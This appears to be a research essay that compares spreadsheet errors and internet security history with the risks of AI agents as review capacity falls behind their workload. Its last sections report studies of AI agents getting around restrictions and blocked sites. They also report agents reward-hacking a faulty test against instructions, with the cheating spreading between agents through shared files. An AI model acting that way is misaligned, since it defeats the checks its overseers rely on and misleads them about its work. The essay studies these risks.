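In a typical laboratory study, researchers describe a business problem in words, ask people to build a spreadsheet that solves it, and compare the result with a known answer. Across 14 such studies, 967 people working alone made errors in an average of 3.9% of cells. Panko considers this normal for human work of similar difficulty. In four large sets of industrial code inspections, programmers made errors in 1.9% to 3.7% of lines.

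Field audits examine spreadsheets that organisations use. Panko's list from 2000 covered 367 audited spreadsheets. Auditors had found errors in 24% of them overall, but in 91% of the 54 audited from 1997 onwards. The later rate was higher because most of the older audits used weaker methods, not because spreadsheets had suddenly become worse. Of the 367 spreadsheets, 273 came from a 1992 British tax audit that counted only errors large enough to require extra tax.

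The later averages have problems too. *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors* (Powell, Baker and Lawson, 2008) examined a version of Panko's list in which 94% of spreadsheets and 5.2% of cells had errors. Three of the list's seven sources were unpublished, and most of the seven gave little or no information about what counted as an error. One study supplied 30 of the 43 spreadsheets behind the 5.2% figure. It had counted "issues" that auditors raised about early versions of financial models, which their developers then revised an average of six times. Without that study, the average falls to about 1.3% of cells, based on only 13 spreadsheets, while the share of spreadsheets with at least one error falls only from 94% to 91%.

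Powell, Baker and Lawson also audited 50 working spreadsheets themselves and found errors in 0.8% to 1.8% of formula cells, depending on how errors were defined. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) objects that their auditors spent an average of only 3.25 hours per spreadsheet and may have missed many errors. That is plausible, since people miss errors even in short exercises. An estimate of 1% to 2% for finished spreadsheets seems reasonable, though the true rate is more likely to be above that range than below it.

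### From a small error rate to a near-certain error

Even a rate of 1% leaves little chance that a large spreadsheet is entirely correct. *Correctness is not enough* (2008) gives the formula:

**chance of at least one error = 1 − (1 − p)^n**

Here p is the share of unique formulas that are wrong and n is the number of unique formulas. A formula copied down a thousand rows counts once, because its author wrote it once. The table applies the equation to error rates of 3.9% (the laboratory average), 1%, 0.4% (the most favourable field audit on Panko's list from 2000) and 0.01%.

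| Error rate per formula | 25 formulas | 100 formulas | 1,000 formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 1% | 10% |
| 0.4% | 10% | 33% | 98% |
| 1% | 22% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 3.9% | 63% | 98% | Over 99.9% |

The calculation assumes that errors are independent and equally likely everywhere, but real errors are more clustered. *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (Powell, Lawson and Baker, 2007) describes an audit of 25 spreadsheets from five organisations. Two researchers checked each spreadsheet separately, then discussed every suspected error with its developer. They confirmed 117 errors, but nine spreadsheets had none. At an error rate of 0.8%, a spreadsheet with only 250 formulas would have a 13% chance of being free of errors, so nine is more than the calculation predicts.

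Part of the explanation is that copying turns one mistake into many wrong cells. Organisations also differ in how carefully they work. At one small consulting firm, none of the five spreadsheets had errors, a result that *In Pursuit of Spreadsheet Excellence* (2008) calls anomalous at first sight because every other study had found some. In another organisation, two spreadsheets had no errors and two others had 22 and 44. The importance of the work did not seem to explain the difference. A spreadsheet for scheduling nurses and doctors was nearly perfect, while a financial firm calculated tax liabilities in the billions with spreadsheets that were hard to understand and error-prone.

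Most of the errors did little damage. Of the 117, 47 had no effect on any result, often because the formula pointed to a wrong cell that happened to hold the right number. Among the 66 others whose effect the researchers could express as a percentage, 47 changed the result by less than 10%. Four changed it by more than 100%, and the largest dollar error was about $110 million. *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008) reports that two professional auditors independently gave Panko data suggesting that about 5% of spreadsheets contain what one called "show stopper" errors. A typical user could therefore work for years without a serious loss, even though most large spreadsheets contained mistakes.

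### Did practice help?

When Panko and a colleague gave three groups the same simple problem, undergraduates made errors in 2.2% of cells, business students with little spreadsheet experience in 2.1%, and business students with at least 250 hours of experience in 1.1%. Panko reports that the differences were not statistically significant, but the experienced group had only 17 members, too few to rule out a real improvement. In other research on human error that Panko cites, novices make at most about twice as many errors as people with more than six months' practice, and error rates hardly fall after that.

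Even experienced developers often made errors. In a 1987 experiment, nine of them built 27 spreadsheets, 63% of which contained errors. Panko notes that the developers were nonetheless highly confident that their spreadsheets were accurate.

It is less clear whether practice makes people better at finding errors. Panko reports that in a 1993 experiment, spreadsheet experience made people faster but did not help them find more errors, while Powell and colleagues report that expertise in accounting and spreadsheets contributed to success in the same experiment. Using a spreadsheet doesn't reliably expose its errors. In one experiment, people built a spreadsheet and later changed some of its inputs to see what would happen. Only 13 of 70 corrected any errors while making these changes, and people also introduced new ones.

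All of this is about individuals. It is harder to say whether the average working spreadsheet improved between the 1980s and the 2000s, because the field audits used different definitions and methods. They show no sign of a large improvement, but they could easily have missed a modest one.

Working in groups made a clearer difference than experience. In one of Panko's experiments, people working alone made errors in 4.6% of cells, while teams of three made errors in 1.0%. At least one error appeared in 86% of the spreadsheets built by individuals, compared with 27% of those built by teams. In another experiment, individuals inspecting a spreadsheet found 63% of its errors, and teams of three found 83%. The teams' advantage was largest for the errors that were hardest to find.

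Few organisations worked this way, partly because few people thought they needed to. In another experiment, students estimated the chance that they had made an error in a spreadsheet they had just built. The median estimate was 10%, but 86% had made at least one. When the instructor revealed this and asked who thought they were among the 14% with no errors, well over half raised their hands. According to Panko, this happens because people remember the mistakes they catch and have no experience of the ones they miss. Each correction makes them feel more careful, but they can't tell from it how many errors are left.

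Professional programmers make mistakes at a similar rate, but they remove roughly 90% of them before delivery, mainly by testing. In one survey of 84 software projects, testing took 27% to 34% of development resources. Panko recommends that spreadsheet developers spend 20% to 40% of their resources on testing. Researchers asked some developers whether they tested that much, and the typical answer was that doing so would be crazy.

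### Three failures

In 2012, the American bank JPMorgan lost about $6 billion on trades in credit derivatives. One of its London staff had built a new model to calculate value at risk, the most that traders would expect to lose on 95 out of 100 trading days. The model ran through a series of spreadsheets, and staff copied and pasted data from one to the next by hand, according to the bank's report, quoted in Business Insider's *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly The Result Of An Error*.

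One formula was supposed to divide the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. If a rate rises from 100 to 110, the correct result is 10 divided by 105, or 9.5%. The faulty formula divided 10 by 210 and gave 4.8%. This halved the measured movements and made the portfolio look safer than it was. The losses came from the trades themselves, so a correct formula might not have prevented them, but the faulty one weakened a warning that managers relied on.

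The second failure came from a full Excel file, not a wrong formula. The file had reached its maximum number of rows, and the remaining records were missing from it. As a result, between 25 September and 2 October 2020, Public Health England, then the national public health agency, failed to pass nearly 16,000 positive Covid tests to the contact-tracing system. *Does Contact Tracing Work?* (Fetzer and Graeber, 2020) puts this at 15% to 20% of England's cases. Patients still received their results, but tracers could not promptly warn the people those patients had met.

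Fetzer and Graeber estimated the harm by comparing areas that had, by chance, lost more cases with areas that had lost fewer. They found that infections and deaths later rose sharply in the areas that had lost more. Findlater, Pierotti and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the impact on health outcomes of an event*, report Fetzer and Graeber's estimate as up to a third more infections and 30% to 40% more deaths. They tested it by following individual people, comparing 15,285 delayed cases with 43,742 others from the same days. Tracing took an average of six days after a positive test for the delayed cases and three for the others.

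The delay should have mattered most for the next set of contacts, the people met by those who did not know they had been exposed. Among these later contacts outside the household, 7.9% caught the virus in the delayed group and 5.9% in the comparison group. Findlater and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in hospital admissions or deaths.

Neither study establishes how many people died because of the error. Findlater and colleagues could count only the contacts that people reported, and deaths were so rare in their data that they could have missed a small effect. A comparison of areas can include infections that tracers never linked to a case, but it can also reflect other differences between the areas. Several of Findlater's co-authors worked for the UK Health Security Agency, which replaced Public Health England. Still, the individual records make the largest estimates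 hard to accept without further evidence. *Effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions as implemented in the UK*, a review, rates the evidence on contact tracing as inconclusive, and the one natural experiment it includes does not suggest a benefit.

Geneticists had a smaller problem that lasted much longer. Excel automatically turns text that looks like a date into a date, so the gene name SEPT2 became 2 September and MARCH1 became 1 March. Researchers published a description of the problem in 2004. In 2016, Mark Ziemann and colleagues checked papers in leading genomics journals that came with gene lists in Excel files, and found such errors in about a fifth of the papers. Although the fault was simple, public and easy to reproduce, the committee that names human genes did not change the names until 2020, 16 years after the published description. SEPT2 became SEPTIN2 and MARCH1 became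 MARCHF1. Microsoft let users switch off the conversion in 2023, 19 years after the description.

### Rules and controls

American law came to cover spreadsheets indirectly, 23 years after VisiCalc was released. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after scandals at Enron and the telephone company WorldCom, which involved fraud and misleading accounts rather than careless formulas. Section 404 requires the managers of listed companies to assess their internal controls over financial reporting, and larger companies must also have an outside auditor examine those controls. Because companies prepare many of their accounts in spreadsheets, managers had to consider who could change the spreadsheets and who checked them.

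In 2011, after the financial crisis, two bank supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued guidance on models that expanded a bulletin from 2000. Banks were to keep an inventory of their models and have people independent of the builders test them. A spreadsheet could count as a model if the bank used it to estimate a quantity such as risk.

An organisation needs an inventory of its spreadsheets so that it can focus its effort on the files that could do most harm, because auditing every file would take too long. Panko reports that intensive audits take about one person-week per spreadsheet. Researchers found 65,806 spreadsheets on the department servers of just two organisations, so auditing them all would take well over a thousand person-years. Auditing only the important files could still leave many to check. When researchers examined all 402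 non-trivial spreadsheets in another organisation, its staff rated 46% of them important or very important.

The evidence that these rules reduced errors is thin. Powell and colleagues wrote in 2008 that a study of an organisation introducing new checks would be ideal, which suggests that they knew of no good one. They audited 25 spreadsheets after section 404 had come into force for large companies, and still found serious errors at a large financial firm. But they had no earlier audit of that firm for comparison, so the rules may have reduced errors without eliminating them.

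JPMorgan's reviewers approved the faulty model in January 2012, nine months after the supervisors issued their guidance. That month, the modeller's supervisor, a trader, urged the modeller to keep up the pressure on the reviewers. A bank can meet a requirement for independent review and still approve a bad model if the reviewers have too little time or influence. Public Health England was neither a bank nor a listed company, so neither set of rules covered its files.

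Simpler controls have better evidence, though most of it comes from laboratories. In one experiment, students given no special guidance made an average of 6.4 errors, while those given advice on planning, simpler formulas or testing made 4.2 to 4.6. Locking formula cells stops users from accidentally typing a number over a formula, an error that one survey found in about 30% of a mining company's spreadsheets. Other surveys found this protection in half or fewer of spreadsheets, though it is built into the software and easy to use.

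### Where the comparison breaks down

Each uncaught error by an AI agent would probably cause a larger loss than the history of spreadsheets suggests. A spreadsheet only calculates, so in most offices someone reads the result before any money is paid, and may notice if it looks absurd. An AI agent can read an invoice, misjudge it and pay it without anyone looking. The Covid failure comes closest to this, because records went missing as they passed from one computer system to another, and nobody noticed for days.

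An auditor can also, in principle, inspect a spreadsheet completely by opening each cell, reading its formula and tracing the numbers it uses. Given the same inputs, the formula produces the same answer. A language model's behaviour comes from billions of parameters that nobody can read in this way, and the same request can produce different answers. People seldom inspected spreadsheets in detail, so these properties helped less than they should have. But when someone did find a faulty formula, they could correct it and be sure the correction would hold.

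Almost all spreadsheet errors are accidents, though some are deliberate. British tax inspectors used software that looked for tricks such as storing a number as text so that a total would leave it out. But nobody was searching the world's spreadsheets for faults to exploit, and a wrong formula did not become more dangerous when other people learned about it. With software connected to the internet, strangers can find a flaw, share it and use it against everyone who has the same program.

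## What happened to security as the internet spread?

Computers on the internet exchange data using shared rules called protocols. Engineers funded by the US Defense Department had written the core protocols by 1981, when the network linked about 200 computers. Billions of people now use the internet, and most of their data still travels by those protocols or close descendants of them. As with the spreadsheet, the core technology changed little while its use grew.

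### A network built on trust

The designers kept the middle of the network simple. The machines there, called routers, only pass data along, and software on the computers at either end does the rest. In *Rethinking the design of the Internet*, Blumenthal and Clark explain the reasoning with the example of file transfer. A file can pick up errors after it leaves the network, so the receiving computer has to check it even if the network is reliable. Keeping the middle simple also lets people add new applications without changing the network.

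This design worked well as long as the people at both ends wanted the exchange to succeed. Blumenthal and Clark consider attacks and spam a predictable result of connecting far more people, with more varied motives.

The number of host computers rose from about 200 in 1982 to over 60,000 in early 1989, according to *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989) by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency. Census Bureau surveys found internet access in 18% of American homes in 1997, about half in 2001 and 72% in 2011. Businesses connected sooner, and by 2011 about 95% of European Union firms with at least ten employees were online. By 2025 the internet had 6 billion users, about three-quarters of the world's population, according to *Year in review 2025* (2025) by ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency.

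Almost everything built on top of the protocols did change. Connections became thousands of times faster, and people added the web, online banking, video and smartphones. New software brought new flaws, so the internet is only a partial precedent for an AI plateau. It is better evidence of what happens when a shared foundation that is hard to replace has a weakness.

In internet routing, for example, networks tell their neighbours which addresses they can reach, and for decades the neighbours mostly accepted these claims without checking them. In 1998 a hacker told Congress that this kind of flaw could be used to bring down the internet in 30 minutes. The Bush administration called a repair vital in 2003, but very little had happened by 2010, according to GigaLaw's *Internet traffic hijackings remain unfixed flaw* (2010). Signed records that let networks check who may announce an address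 did not cover half of all routes until 2024, 26 years after the warning. A network that signs its own addresses gains little until others check the signatures, so each had reason to wait. The victims of a misdirected route were often bystanders. In 2008 a Pakistani telephone company tried to block YouTube inside Pakistan but took it offline for much of the world.

### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a worm, a program that copies itself between computers without anyone's help. According to GAO, it exploited flaws in two common utility programs, guessed passwords, and used lists of trusted computers from which people could log in without a password. It destroyed no files, but the copies piled up and slowed the infected machines. As it spread through the network, it looked like any other traffic.

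Nobody knows how many computers the worm infected. The usual figure of 6,000 reportedly came from estimating that 10% of the machines at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology were infected and applying that rate to the whole internet. A Harvard researcher who asked users put the number at 1,000 to 3,000 and the losses at $100,000 to $10 million. The sites that owned the computers bore these losses, mostly in staff time.

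Programmers at the University of California, Berkeley, published fixes within two days, but several commercial vendors reportedly still had none after a month. Officials at one vendor told GAO that a single fix could require about 12 different patches, that a careless patch could open new holes, and that sending a patch to thousands of users could cost millions of dollars. Many people who ran research computers did so part-time, and some avoided new software versions because those might contain errors too.

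That autumn, intruders also broke into the Lawrence Livermore laboratory and the research organisation Mitre through a different flaw, which Berkeley had patched in October. Mitre had repaired many of its computers, but not the one the intruders found. Livermore was still waiting for another vendor to supply the patch. A published patch shows attackers where the flaw is, so people have to install it before attackers use the flaw against them.

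Within two weeks of the worm, the Defense Department's research agency set up the first Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT), with five staff at Carnegie Mellon University and more than 100 specialists on call. CERT could coordinate repairs and give advice, but it had no authority to enforce its advice. Weak passwords, which the worm had exploited, persisted for decades afterward. Researchers had shown before 1988 that they could guess up to 30% of passwords from the account name and a couple of variations.

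### The worms of 2001 to 2003

Software companies in the 1990s had little reason to fix this. According to the Lowy Institute, the hacking group L0pht argued that companies gained from shipping products quickly rather than from making them secure. An executive at a Linux security company, quoted by UPI (2001), also complained that software makers cared about "time to market and ease of use, not security". Their customers had to deal with the consequences. The ILOVEYOU virus, which spread by email in May 2000, affected most American federal agencies, and many spent countless staff hours on it, according to GAO's *Information Security* (2000).

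The worms that followed and the two large attacks of 2017 exploited flaws in Microsoft products after the company had published patches for them.

| Attack | Patch published | Outbreak | Time to install the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red | 18 June 2001 | 19 July 2001 | 31 days |
| Slammer | 24 July 2002 | 25 January 2003 | 185 days |
| Blaster | 16 July 2003 | 11 August 2003 | 26 days |
| WannaCry | 14 March 2017 | 12 May 2017 | 59 days |
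| NotPetya | 14 March 2017 | 27 June 2017 | 105 days |

The Code Red worm infected about 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours. The Slammer worm infected about 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, too fast for anyone to respond, so only owners who had protected their machines beforehand escaped. It disabled thousands of Bank of America cash machines and disrupted an emergency call centre near Seattle. Again, the losses fell mainly on the computers' owners and on people who depended on those computers.

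Microsoft changed course in January 2002, when Bill Gates told employees to put security ahead of new features. The company stopped most work on Windows for about two months while thousands of programmers took security training and reviewed old code. In October 2003 it began releasing patches on a fixed day each month so that customers could plan for them. In 2004, nearly 16 years after the Morris worm, an update to Windows XP switched on a firewall by default, which protected people who had never heard of the software's flaws. Large worms became less common afterwards, though Conficker infected millions of computers from late 2008.

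### Disclosure and encryption

Before 2003, an American company that lost its customers' personal data could usually keep quiet, and the customers bore the risk of fraud without knowing why. California's breach-notification law, which took effect that July, required companies to tell them. By 2018, all 50 states had such a law. Sasha Romanosky and colleagues estimated in 2011 that these laws had reduced identity theft from breaches by about 6% on average. The effect was modest, but the laws also moved some of the cost of breaches to the companies that held the data, and gave researchers a record of breaches to count.

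Encryption of web traffic took longer still. The browser company Netscape released a working system in 1995, and shops and banks soon used it for payments, but most other pages remained readable to anyone who could intercept them. In 2010 a free browser add-on called Firesheep let people take over the accounts of others on the same open Wi-Fi network. Encryption did not cover half of the pages that Firefox users loaded until early 2017, 22 years after Netscape's release.

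A major reason for the delay was that website owners had to buy and renew certificates, while the benefit went to visitors, who seldom noticed when a site lacked one. From late 2015 a non-profit service, Let's Encrypt, issued certificates free and automatically, and in 2018 Google's Chrome browser began labelling all unencrypted pages "not secure". Encryption then spread quickly. As with the Windows firewall, protection became common once a few organisations had made it the easy choice for everyone else.

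### WannaCry and NotPetya

The attacks of 2017 relied on a Windows flaw that the US National Security Agency had found and kept secret for its own use. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the agency's leaked tool for exploiting it in April 2017, a month after Microsoft had patched the flaw. *Global Cyberspace Is Safer than You Think* (Jardine, 2015) had recommended that governments disclose such flaws within roughly six months to a year of finding them.

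WannaCry encrypted the files on more than 200,000 computers and demanded payment. English hospitals cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, and the British government put the cost to the health service at £92 million. Patients therefore suffered some of the harm caused by hospital managers' failure to install patches.

NotPetya began as a Russian military attack on Ukraine, hidden in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. It spread to multinational firms such as the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck, and the White House estimated the total damage at $10 billion. NotPetya also collected passwords from the machines it infected and used them to reach patched computers. An organisation could therefore lose its whole network through one unpatched machine, even if it had patched all its other computers.

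### More dangerous, or only larger?

Jardine argues that people should measure cybercrime as they measure murder, in proportion to the population. A city of 100,000 with 1,000 violent crimes a year is safer than a town of 1,000 with 100. Jardine took figures for 2008 to 2014, mostly from security companies, and divided them by measures of the internet's size.

| Measure | Change in the count | Change relative to size |
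|---|---|---|
| New software flaws | Up 18% | Down 37% per user |
| Malicious web domains | Down 46% | Down 67% per domain |
| Hijacked computers | Down 80% | Down 89% per user |
| Recorded web attacks | 60 times as many | 32 times as many per user |

Jardine made 13 such comparisons, including several on the cost of data breaches, and counted 12 as improving relative to the internet's size. Jardine concluded that cyberspace is far safer than people commonly think.

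Dividing by a growing number always makes a trend look better than the raw count, so it proves little that every comparison looked better as a rate. Security improved only if the rate itself fell, and whether it did sometimes depended on Jardine's choices. Web attacks count as improving only because the comparison starts in 2012. Newly exploited flaws that software makers did not yet know about became more common per user but less common per website, and Jardine preferred the per-website measure.

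Flaws per user is also an odd measure of danger. If a billion more people install Windows, the measure falls, but each flaw endangers more people and no individual becomes safer. Jardine acknowledges that the number of programs in use would be a better divisor, but nobody knows that number. The same problem would arise with AI if many firms used one model, since dividing its known flaws by its users would make it look safer with every new customer.

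The fall in hijacked computers is the best evidence for Jardine's view because both the raw count and the rate fell. The rise in web attacks is evidence against it, but those figures come from one company, and part of the rise could reflect wider monitoring. The Register's *Cyber-security's dirty little secret* (2015) put "research" in quotation marks and highlighted Jardine's admission that the available data were relatively poor.

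Jardine (2017), in *Sometimes Three Rights Really Do Make a Wrong*, argues that the totals can also mislead because security can improve for every type of device while getting worse overall. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Suppose 90% of devices are computers and 10% are cheap internet-connected cameras, and attackers hack 2% of the computers and 20% of the cameras each year. The overall rate is 3.8%. If those rates later fall to 1% and 15% but cameras grow to half of all devices, the overall rate rises to 8%.

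Jardine used simulated data to show that this could happen, but not that it did. Even if it did, the overall increase would be real harm. In 2016 attackers used a network of hijacked cameras and recorders, many still using factory passwords, to cut off access to Twitter, Netflix and other large sites, even for people who had secured their own computers. The paradox could matter for AI too. If most new tasks came from the least careful group of users, total harm per task might rise even as each group became more careful.

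### Does the balance between attack and defence ever shift?

Maxwell Tabarrok makes a broader case for calm in "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes". He notes that neither attackers nor defenders have won outright, even though computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s. He also points out that deaths in war, as a share of population, show almost no long-run trend from 1400 to 2013, despite the arrival of machine guns, aircraft and tanks. He suggests that the balance holds because attackers also have to defend themselves, so a new weapon seldom helps only one side.

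That explanation fits rival states better than crime. A hospital has no use for a tool that breaks into other people's computers, and a ransomware gang has much less to protect. War deaths are also a poor gauge of how technology affects the balance, because they depend on alliances and politics too. None of this evidence covers attacks that use AI. A reply, *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, nonetheless agrees that the question is central to whether people could defend themselves against a hostile AI.

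*A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance* gives a better explanation of why losses might stay stable. If $10,000 worth of drones could sink a $10 billion aircraft carrier, the carrier's owner would pay for any defence that cost less than the ship. Defenders can afford to spend more against a new weapon that threatens more. Losses can therefore stay steady while spending on defence rises, and Jardine's comparisons of attacks and breaches mostly leave out that spending. The explanation also depends on defenders seeing the threat coming and owning what they are protecting. The software companies of the 1990s could have prevented many attacks cheaply, but most of the losses fell on other people.

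### Total harm, harm per use and the largest single harm

Much of this disagreement comes from confusing three quantities: total harm, which is what everyone loses in a year; harm per use, which is that total divided by how much people use the technology; and the largest single harm, which is the loss from the worst event. The worms of 1988 and 2017 show how far these can diverge. The figures below use GAO's estimate of half a million internet users in 1988 and about 3.5 billion in 2017, and ignore inflation.

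| | Morris worm, 1988 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of vulnerable or connected computers infected | About 2–10% of internet hosts | WannaCry: well under 0.1% of Windows computers |
| Loss from the event | $100,000 to $10 million | NotPetya: about $10 billion |
| Loss per internet user | $0.20 to $20 | About $3 |

WannaCry infected a far smaller share of computers than the Morris worm did, and NotPetya's cost per user falls within the range for 1988. Yet NotPetya cost at least 1,000 times as much as the Morris worm. Single events cannot establish a trend, but these show how both Jardine and the pessimists could be right.

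Dan Geer, a security researcher, made this objection to Jardine within months. Geer (2015) explains that average rates are reassuring when losses cluster around a typical size, but misleading when a few huge events account for much of the total. He believes online losses are of the second kind, and data breaches fit that pattern. Jardine reports that American breaches exposed 55 million records in 2005 and 2.4 billion in 2016, a billion of them in a single breach at Yahoo. The cost figures in Jardine's 2015 study left out breaches of more than 100,000 records.

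When losses follow this pattern, wider use raises the worst loss even if each use is as safe as before. Suppose the chance that an incident costs more than some large amount x is proportional to 1/x^a, where a smaller a means that extreme losses are more common. The largest loss among n incidents then grows roughly as:

**largest loss ∝ n^(1/a)**

With 100 times as many incidents, the largest loss would be about 10 times as big if a is 2, and 100 times as big if a is 1, because more incidents mean more chances of an extreme loss.

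People also keep connecting more valuable things to the internet. In 1988 a worm could waste researchers' time, but by 2017 one could stop ships from unloading and surgeons from operating. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike caused similar disruption without an attacker.

A long run of small losses is weak evidence of how bad a combination of known flaws could be. The Nimda worm of September 2001 spread by five methods at once, which Geer says no earlier virus had done, and left a back door, a hidden way back into the computers it infected. An older virus made modems dial 911, the American emergency number, and telephone exchanges kept such calls open until the dispatcher hung up. Geer argues that anyone who had sent the older virus through Nimda's back door could have jammed emergency lines across the country by morning. Nobody tried, so whether it would have worked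 is unknown, and Nimda appears in the statistics only as another worm.

During an AI plateau, a firm deciding whether to use an agent would mostly care about harm per task. Insurers and governments would also have to plan for total harm and the worst case. The worst case would depend heavily on which systems organisations had connected to the same models, such as payment systems or hospital records, so it could grow even in years when the failure rate fell.

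## Do accidents multiply when the same AI does more work?

Suppose an organisation's AI agents carry out one million tasks a day and do something harmful or wrong in 1 of every 10,000, or 100 failures a day. Reviewers check a random 20% of the tasks and stop every failure they see, so they catch 20 and miss 80. The organisation then gives the same agents ten times as much work without hiring more reviewers. The agents now fail 1,000 times a day, but the reviewers can check only 2% of the tasks, so they still catch 20 failures and now miss 980. Ten times as much work has led to about twelve times as many uncaught failures.

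If N is the number of tasks, R the number that reviewers can check and p the failure rate, then:

**uncaught failures = p × (N − R)**

Uncaught failures grow faster than the work because the number of reviews stays fixed. To get back to 80 uncaught failures a day, the organisation would have to check 92% of the tasks, which means 46 times as many reviews, or cut the failure rate to about 1 in 122,500 tasks.

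The example assumes that the failure rate stays the same, that reviewers stay equally careful and that one agent's failure doesn't make another's more likely. Research from 2026 casts doubt on all three, though some of it suggests less harm than the example does.

### Reliability on easy questions

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to answer correctly across repeated tries and all four variants in a group, they averaged 86%.

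Part of that drop comes from small error rates adding up, as they did in large spreadsheets. A model that is right 97% of the time on independent questions will get four in a row right only 89% of the time. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and doesn't notice and correct its mistakes, it will get all the steps of a 20-step task right only 82% of the time.

These scores don't measure the failure rate in everyday work. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries, so the exam is harder for AI than a random set of easy questions. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's own tests of its model Claude Mythos Preview, gives a figure closer to the example's 1 in 10,000. Anthropic's monitoring found the model working around a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of its outputs. But an agent may produce many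 outputs in one task, and ordinary mistakes are probably more common than this kind of misbehaviour.

The exam also shows how the failure rate could rise without any change in the models. Questions about images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting models reason for longer helped much less with those than with text. A company that moved its agents from typed invoices to scanned ones could see more errors. Switching to a cheaper model could also increase errors if that model was less reliable. Among 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, consistency scores ranged from 19% to 92%.

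### More changes, fewer human checks

The best evidence on review comes from a software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of pull requests, or proposed code changes, they completed each month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Output per active developer rose from 21 pull requests a month to 44.

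The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. These figures imply that the number of pull requests with no human review grew roughly ninefold. For every 100 pull requests before the change, about 11 had no human review. Later there were 310, and about 99 had none.

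Even so, the share of changes that developers later undid did not rise. One likely reason is that automated reviewers took over much of the checking, covering 19% of pull requests at first and 84% by the end. Automated review can grow with the work, unlike a fixed staff, so the example at the start is too pessimistic for organisations that use it well.

Reverts are a crude measure of quality, though, because they leave out mistakes that nobody has found yet and code that works but is hard to maintain. He and colleagues consider their results evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but not proof that quality held up. Anthropic also released two much stronger coding models during the study, which may have made up for some of the lost human review, and there would be no such improvements during a plateau.

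Human review has declined elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and that rate held steady throughout the study. For pull requests with signs of AI use, the rate was typically 8 percentage points lower. This gap disappeared when the analysis weighted by contributor, so it may reflect the habits of a few prolific people more than a general loss of care. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the rate fell below 30%. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, so AI cannot fully explain why it is lower than other contributors' rate.

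### Why people stop checking

Reviewers can fall behind because they have too much to do, but people also choose to check less as they come to trust a system. In Anthropic's data on its coding agent, people with 750 sessions let the agent act without step-by-step approval about twice as often as newcomers did.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan showed how this kind of trust can go wrong in a 1996 book about the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had damaged rubber seals in the booster rockets on several earlier flights, though the design allowed for no such damage. But the shuttles kept returning safely, and engineers and managers came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. In her account, the people involved mostly followed the rules, and each decision seemed reasonable because it went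 only slightly further than the one before.

The same thing could happen when a user sees an agent do something it should not and nothing bad follows. For example, the agent might get around a blocked website and come back with the right answer. The user has little reason to object, and after a few such cases may stop thinking of the block as a limit.

Most users may never see a warning sign. Someone who gives an agent 20 tasks every working day gives it about 5,000 a year. If the agent fails once in 10,000 tasks, that person has a 61% chance of seeing no failures all year. But a company with 1,000 such employees should expect 500 failures a year. Employees who see none could easily conclude that checking is a waste of time, the same mistake made by the spreadsheet users who had no experience of the errors they missed.

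People who relax their approval of an agent's actions aren't always being careless, since Anthropic's experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Watching for trouble works if the agent's failures are visible while it is working, but less well for errors such as a plausible payment to the wrong supplier.

### When agents copy one another

Agents that share their work can also change one another's behaviour, so their failures are not independent. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, in which the models' parameters stayed fixed. Reward hacking means passing an automatic check by cheating. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests was faulty, so correct code failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway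 or report the fault.

Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a file that listed their teammates' earlier submissions and whether the system had accepted them. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. At those rates, 13% of agents would cheat if a tenth of them saw an accepted cheat, and 49% would if half did. A company could therefore increase the share of its agents that cheat just by letting more of them read one another's work.

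Vaid also tested whether rejecting the cheats would stop the spread. An AI reviewer read the code and let through only 1 of 172 cheats. But the rejected code stayed in the shared file, where it gave other agents a working method to copy, and 34% of the agents that saw it cheated. Hiding rejected work from other agents might therefore be as useful as catching it.

In a further experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each. After a few rounds, 30% of agents were cheating where the honest agents posted no warnings, compared with 12% where they warned others about the faulty test.

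The spread had limits. None of the 3,055 agents cheated when the networks moved on to a second problem. In another experiment, agents that had seen a cheat accepted often cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, but the effect largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only written notes. Companies could probably contain much of this spread by starting new agents regularly.

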